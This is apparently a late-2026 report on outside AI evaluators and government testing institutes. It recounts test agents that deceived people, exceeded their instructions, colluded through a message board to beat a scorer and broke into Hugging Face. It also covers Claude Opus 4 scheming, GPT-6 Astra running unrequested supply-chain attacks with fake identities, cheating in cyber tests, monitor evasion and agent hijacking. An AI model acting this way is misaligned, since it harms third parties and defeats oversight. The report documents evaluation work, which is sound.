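The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts, and they may not conflict. An employee could have broken a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The case shows that what evaluators learn can depend heavily on what the company counts as sensitive. If employees don't know what they are allowed to say, they may tell evaluators very little, even in an approved interview. OpenAI could help by publishing clear rules on what its staff can share with evaluators and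 promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### The first reports

The summary that METR and Redwood published on 22 October is the clearest public result so far of work inside OpenAI. The company said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They had examined the system as of 21 July or earlier, so their findings were three months old when published.

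METR also published a report in early November on how much AI is speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic. Accenture does not appear to have published any findings from its embedded work by the start of December. Apollo did not announce a start date, but even if its team began on the day OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months would not end until mid-March 2027.

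## What have private and nonprofit evaluators found and changed?

The embedded schemes have produced few public results, but private and nonprofit evaluators have worked with leading AI companies for several years. They have given the public important information that the companies had not. Releases that their findings stopped or delayed are much harder to find.

### A small sector with more money

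Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and still had fewer than 50 in October. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

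Donors and investors have greatly increased their funding for evaluators. METR's $71 million in new commitments is more than five times its 2024 income, though donors may spread the payments over several years. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August. CNBC points out that the leading developers, by comparison, have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

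In one six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR's team used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, equal to 3% of METR's income for 2024. OpenAI provided the access for free.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That six-day investigation is probably the most important work outside evaluators have done so far. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research later explained in detail how the attack happened, though no outside evaluator discovered it.

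*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to faulty tasks in a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden text. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory, the system they downloaded software from.

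Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not running, and some hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

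About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. This fits Alex Mallen's view that current models don't cheat to achieve long-term goals, but that is not very reassuring, because the agents did serious damage in pursuit of a test score.

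OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 26 June an agent gained full control of Artifactory, where agents were already leaving each other messages. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating through Artifactory again by the following evening.

#### What the investigators received

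Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices during three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The team received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. As a check on the evidence OpenAI had selected, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

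#### What they could not check

The investigation had several large gaps:

- The main model: about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so the investigators could not test how it behaved in other situations.
- Other incidents: the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. It left out similar behaviour during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
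- OpenAI's response: the agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.
- The transcripts: about 7% contained results that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. The fakes were small and obvious, but the investigators may have missed better ones.
- The analysis: the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

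According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of this kind needs the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. The team could not do any of this with the main model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

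Wijk and colleagues also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned at the time. It provides much less evidence about why the model had learned to behave this way or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, questions that matter more for preventing another attack.

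### What METR found inside other companies

METR had described the general danger two months earlier in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the same on a much larger scale.

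For the same project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. Monitors can read current models' reasoning, so METR thinks these models would find it very hard to do the same.

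METR made compromises to get this access. It offered the companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises may have been reasonable to get four competitors to take part, but readers can't tell from the report which company has the weakest safeguards.

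#### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risks from automated research, partly by surveying how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found its conclusion inadequately supported, because the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

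Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access for about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR published two reports on 5 November. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up and thought most of it came from AI itself.

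The estimate of the speed-up is better supported than the explanation for it. Staff using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR itself had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The speed-up may also apply only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test.

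METR disagreed with Anthropic on two points that matter for safety. It found that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is some evidence that it will criticise the company despite wanting good relations with it.

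Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI development could increase the risk METR was measuring. A second outside team with the same access could check the evidence without making it public.

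About six weeks before this finding, Anthropic had used its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to report an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR gave a higher estimate, offered an outside judgement about the cause and directly challenged the company's risk report.

### Have outside findings changed a release?

The best-known case in which an outside evaluator may have changed a model is Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, when it released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice was clear and apparently correct, but Anthropic said its own tests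 had also found similar behaviour in the early version, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 came too late to affect the launch. Anthropic released the model in February 2026, and METR published its reviews of two versions of the report on 12 March. The report assesses the risk that the model would deliberately undermine people's work. METR (2026) saw an unredacted copy and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly, but criticised parts of it. After a similar review in 2025, METR cautioned that its methods would not be robust if a developer tried to game them.

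On the public record, no outside finding in 2026 appears to have stopped or delayed a release, but one developer's own tests apparently did. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Hugging Face attack and the outside report on it may have made OpenAI more cautious, but there is no public evidence of how much they influenced the decision.

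Developers' own tests have two advantages over outside evaluations. They can begin during training, when plans are still fairly easy to change, whereas outside evaluators often start only shortly before a launch. The people who run them also work for the company that decides whether to launch. An outside evaluator can only advise, and a developer that has already announced a launch date has a strong reason to put off dealing with a worrying result.

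Some critics argue that outside evaluation achieves little unless the law obliges companies to act on the results, and that it distracts from efforts to pass such laws. Others reply that evaluators' findings have helped pass laws. The record supports the critics if cancelled launches are the only measure of influence, but that measure is too narrow. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system. After METR's November reports, Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress and to take new safety and security measures. These changes are useful, but each company decided what to do, and outsiders have yet to confirm the results.

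### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Evaluators have also failed to be open about their own ties to developers. Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

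Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. No evidence has emerged that it broke this promise, but outsiders had no good way to check. Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between versions of a model, and the chosen version's score would then overstate how well it does on new problems.

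Epoch then published the terms of the arrangement, including OpenAI's ownership of the 300 problems OpenAI had commissioned. Epoch also set aside another 50 or so problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This gave users a much better idea of what the public model could do. It doesn't prove that the original 25% was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

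The set-aside problems are a stronger remedy than the promise of openness, because they let Epoch check whether a model scores higher on problems whose answers OpenAI has. But with only 50 set-aside problems, Epoch could detect only a large difference, since the standard error at a score of 50% would be about 7 percentage points.

### Companies that invite nobody

Evaluators can test public models without the developer's invitation, as METR did with DeepSeek-R1. Kinniment and colleagues also based their November update on public models. Independent benchmark scores are therefore available for most leading models, including those from companies that don't take part in outside assessments.

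An evaluator's conclusions can depend on access to unreleased models. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, after one jump with Claude Mythos Preview, progress had continued at much the same rate. METR saw a clearer acceleration because it could include three newer models that Anthropic was using internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders would have known about the damage but little about the agents' reasoning.

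Because outside evaluation is voluntary, the companies that let evaluators in receive the most criticism. Anthropic has faced detailed public objections to its risk reports because it shared them with METR, while nobody has published a comparable assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research at Google, Meta or xAI. Comparing companies by the number of problems outsiders have found would probably make the more open ones seem more dangerous, even if they aren't.

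## What have the British and American government institutes achieved?

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs developers' fees or donations. Both can also draw on the expertise of their countries' security agencies. But neither has a legal right to test a model, so like most private evaluators, they depend on developers to give them access.

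The two institutes have since developed very differently. The British institute, AISI, publishes new work several times most months. The American one, CAISI, has had three names, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Britain's science department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
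| Mandate | Research on what advanced AI can do and how to reduce its risks; no power to set rules | Testing of models, guidelines and standards; no power to set rules |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | Very small; an acting director in November 2026 |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with developers, in doubt for part of autumn 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
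| Publications | About 40 posts and reports from January to October 2026 | None of its own by November 2026, after a halt that Congress questioned in August |
| Clearest effect | Advice to British organisations on defending their networks | Discovery of two security flaws in an OpenAI product |

CAISI, the American institute, has about one eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press, which estimated the British figure. In six months of 2026, METR secured commitments worth seven times CAISI's yearly budget.

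### AISI's software and tests

AISI grew out of a government taskforce and recruited quickly. By May 2024 it had announced an office in San Francisco, near many of the companies whose models it tests. Ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025 to stress crime and national security, but its research is still broader than the new name suggests. In 2026 AISI studied whether AI systems disclose that they are machines when asked, and how the wording of a question affects how much they flatter users.

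The British institute's most widely useful product may be Inspect, free testing software that it released in April 2024. Inspect provides the parts that most evaluations need, including prompts, tools for the model, multi-turn conversations and AI models to grade the answers. If two teams run a test in Inspect with the same settings, any difference between their scores is less likely to come from the testing software. However, a single bug in shared software can distort many teams' results.

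AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, secure environments for running agents and a program for analysing transcripts. Another tool, optstop, repeats each task until the estimated result is precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money. To get a standard error of 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs 100 attempts at a task that a model passes half the time, but only 19 at one it passes 95% of the time.

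AISI published its first model tests in May 2024. Later that year it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Its best-known tests now concern hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. At expert level, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of attempts, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is probably too small to matter. The standard error would be almost 5 points for a single attempt at each of 95 tasks, and only some of the 95 are at expert level. The 19-point jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

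In July 2026, AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried it at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action that serves the task's goal as cheating.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Because a developer can restrict access to a closed model but nobody can recall an open one, the gap is a rough estimate of how long defenders have between when a dangerous ability first appears and when anyone can get it.

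#### The persuasion study

AISI has also tested how AI influences ordinary people. In a study published in the journal *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used 19 models and more than 700 issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. Extra training in persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual had smaller effects.

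The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An evaluator who measured only a model's size would miss much of the risk, because a small group could train a modest model to persuade. However, the effect in a real campaign could be much smaller, because the participants had agreed to talk about politics, while a voter who sees a political chatbot online can close the window.

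### The supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

During AISI's tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project, meaning it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. AISI then drew on earlier incidents to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before the model's public release, using a simulation so that no real system could be harmed.

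In 29.2% of AISI's test runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which should block this activity in normal use.

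The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol in 48 runs each. If those are the counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how clearly Astra was breaking its instructions. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. (Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.) AISI then made the limits explicit by listing the local systems the test covered and ruling out everything else. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain some of the attacks but not all.

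OpenAI's own tests produced very different results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the company's launch announcement said Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48% of the time. The announcement left out the independent findings about supply-chain attacks, which appeared only in the longer system card. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought Astra much better behaved than Sol, when AISI's test had found the opposite.

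AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model was aware of the simulation. Astra may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. AISI still thinks the model might attempt this outside a simulation, partly because an earlier model had done so. The method also works best for failures that somebody has already seen. AISI describes finding entirely new kinds of failure as an urgent and open problem.

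### What AISI's findings have changed

AISI has had the most visible influence on cyber defence. AISI and the American company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models broke into. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. When AISI published the results on 1 December, the NCSC issued advice on them. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or repair.

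The NCSC also used AISI's measurements of open-weight models to predict that abilities like Astra's would probably be available to everyone during 2027. This illustrates what a government institute can add, because a private evaluator could have run the same test but not turned the result into official advice on the day of publication.

The effect on security is unknown, because no one has measured how many organisations followed the advice. Much of the advice was familiar, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC said only the urgency was new. Engadget reported that an AI-powered attack had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days around the time of the announcement, so the government has not yet secured all its own systems.

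AISI's influence on developers is harder to trace. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the American and British institutes with improvements to its products, including stronger safeguards against biological misuse after joint testing. But OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and it released Astra despite AISI's findings. AISI had no power to delay the launch. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements, and offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

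#### A setback in its own laboratory

AISI's reputation for competence suffered when agents in its tests acted against real people in July. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' internet access, but not at all surprised that they attacked real targets. AISI's report had described such open access as common practice among evaluators, but that is a weak defence for an institute that advises others on containing agents.

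AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the security changes it had promised and could resume most of its work. AISI had also promised to have METR review the incident independently, though the two had not yet agreed the scope. No regulator checks a public institute's experiments, so this review would set a useful precedent.

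### How AISI lost access to a model

AISI's ability to test the strongest models depends on decisions by companies and the American government. Britain has no major AI developer of its own. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations and did not let AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

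Three weeks later the problem seemed to be spreading. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

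The American argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government may reasonably want time to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But AISI only needs to test the model, which it can do without holding a copy. A delay also has drawbacks for the United States, because American companies use the same open-source software that Astra attacked in AISI's simulation, and they benefit when another skilled team finds the problem before release.

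It is also unclear how consistently the White House applied its policy. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the American government had already finished with Astra, or the two companies interpreted the request differently. Anthropic had particular reason to be cautious because the American government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

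The British government then negotiated, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before their release. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express reports that AISI was already testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that the announcement did not name all of them. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

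When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The dispute lasted only about six weeks and seems to have done little long-term damage to AISI's work. By December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it planned to test other companies' models on the same network. But models can change a great deal in six weeks, and AISI had no legal means of getting access sooner.

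### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it more responsibility for American competitiveness, including assessing foreign AI systems. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. President Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

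It continued its technical work after the changes of name. In July 2025 its experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws impossible to exploit, but the experts combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

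This case is stronger evidence of an effect than most, because OpenAI could not describe it without admitting a weakness in its own product. It also shows why an evaluator's range of skills matters. A specialist in language models might not have found the two flaws, and a specialist in ordinary software security might have dismissed them as harmless.

#### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also found that agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

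Developers have had a chance to train their models against common jailbreaks, so the 94% figure partly measures how much effort DeepSeek had put into blocking the one tested. A refusal rate also means less for an open-weight model, because a criminal can download the model and train the refusals away. The hijacking result is more useful to ordinary customers, who could lose data or money if an attacker took over their agent. A department whose job includes promoting American technology has an interest in results that make American models look better, even if its scientists are scrupulous.

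This last concern is smaller for hacking ability, because there has been an outside check. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI's own measurements of other Chinese models also showed a gap of several months. The claim that Chinese models were behind at hacking therefore doesn't depend on the American institute alone. These checks don't cover CAISI's earlier figures for jailbreaks and hijacking.

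#### Guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It explains how to choose a test that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. It addresses some of the most common faults in the field, such as the lack of uncertainty estimates, which the Oxford review found in most benchmark papers. The guide is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether developers, buyers and academic journals follow it.

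NIST has also begun to run tests whose data it keeps private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a scheme announced in July that grades models' performance in selected areas.

### The DualChem benchmark

DualChem tests how models handle chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and prepares data for AI systems, developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject.

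DualChem's 600 questions are ambiguous because the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas most earlier tests used plainly harmful requests. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis methods and the handling of information. Experts assembled them, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models on them.

Models typically answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the best models' lead is much larger than chance would produce. The results on judgement were more worrying. Models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low,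 but found no such pattern.

It is worrying that the models' answers didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit, but this doesn't mean the models should have refused most of the questions. Nearly everyone who asks how to make an ordinary chemical has a legitimate reason, and a model that refused at random would be less useful and no safer.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team also wanted to know how much AI could help a beginner. As the biology trial with beginners showed, a set of questions can give only indirect evidence of this, because making a chemical also takes equipment, materials and practice.

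Scale keeps the questions secret to prevent contamination, so readers depend on Scale and CAISI to find any errors. Scale also has commercial ties to the industry, since Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. Government involvement reduces the risk of bias, especially if CAISI's own staff can rerun the tests, but an outside check of a sample of the questions would be better.

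### A small centre close to the White House

DualChem was released through Scale when CAISSI was publishing little. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November, the Associated Press had found no public explanation.

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. AISI has also changed directors recently, from Adam Beaumont to Henry de Zoete, but it kept publishing.

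In autumn 2026, the administration asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will increase secrecy and make privacy, consumer protection and civil rights lower priorities.

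Others think closeness to the president could help. An office with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence on its own, and the White House could give it money, prominence and a way to make companies pay attention. The British experience gives some support to this argument. AISI is part of a government department and regained its access because a minister lobbied for it, so an institute that kept its distance from politicians might still lack access.

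AISI has published a highly unflattering account of its own accident and critical findings about products from companies that Britain wants to work with. Political backing is compatible with useful testing as long as the results are published. CAISI now has a closer link to the White House, but there is no sign that it will start publishing again or get a larger budget. Until one of those things happens, the benefits of that link are hypothetical, while readers already have less information than a year ago. Publishing results regularly, including those that embarrass the government or a company, would do most to answer the critics.

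OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is slightly awkward, but a developer that wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to ask for a stronger tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if companies are also supposed to hire their own outside evaluators. Unlike hired evaluators, a government tester can use classified knowledge of real threats, and no developer can end its contract. The use of classified knowledge is the basis of a separate testing scheme, in which the central figure is the head of an intelligence agency.

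### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary system for testing whether advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critical analysis by the science policy organisation, explains the main steps:

- National security agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities.
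- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models exceed the classified threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models" but gives no public definition.
- Participating developers let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
- The government works with industry to choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does.

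Thirty days is long by current standards. It is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the AEF-1 standard suggests for an independent evaluation, whereas SecureBio had only four working days with GPT-6 Astra. Early access could also give power companies and similar organisations time to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

Classifying the tests prevents contamination and may keep attackers from learning which weaknesses matter most, but it also hides mistakes. The agencies could keep the tasks secret and still publish their general method, error rates and the number of models they have tested.

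The federation's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it. If the director chooses a bad threshold, no outside expert could notice. The NSA also carries out hacking operations abroad, so it could have its own uses for a powerful model and may not be a neutral judge of who else should have it.

The federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience working with the agencies concerned. They don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the federation considers both manageable.

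This would make the assessment more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department would appoint the centres, already has contracts with them, and includes the NSA. The centres would still be a clear improvement, because a second team could catch technical errors even if it was reluctant to challenge a political decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that companies can see why the government accepted or rejected them.

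The White House met its deadline for the testing framework. It announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it did not release the document, the measures the framework uses or a date when companies would begin to follow it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

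The framework remained unpublished in September. The federation was still calling for public criteria on 9 October, and no version appears to have been published by early December. Companies may already be using the framework, but outsiders can't tell which models the government has tested under it or whether any have crossed the threshold.

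## What has international cooperation on testing achieved?

The British and American institutes also belong to an international network with eight other members. The network has published reports on three joint testing exercises and one guide to good practice. The exercises mainly examined testing methods and showed why competent teams can get different scores for the same model. None of the reports describes a test of an unreleased model, so the network has offered little help to governments or developers deciding whether to release one.

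### The network and its change of name

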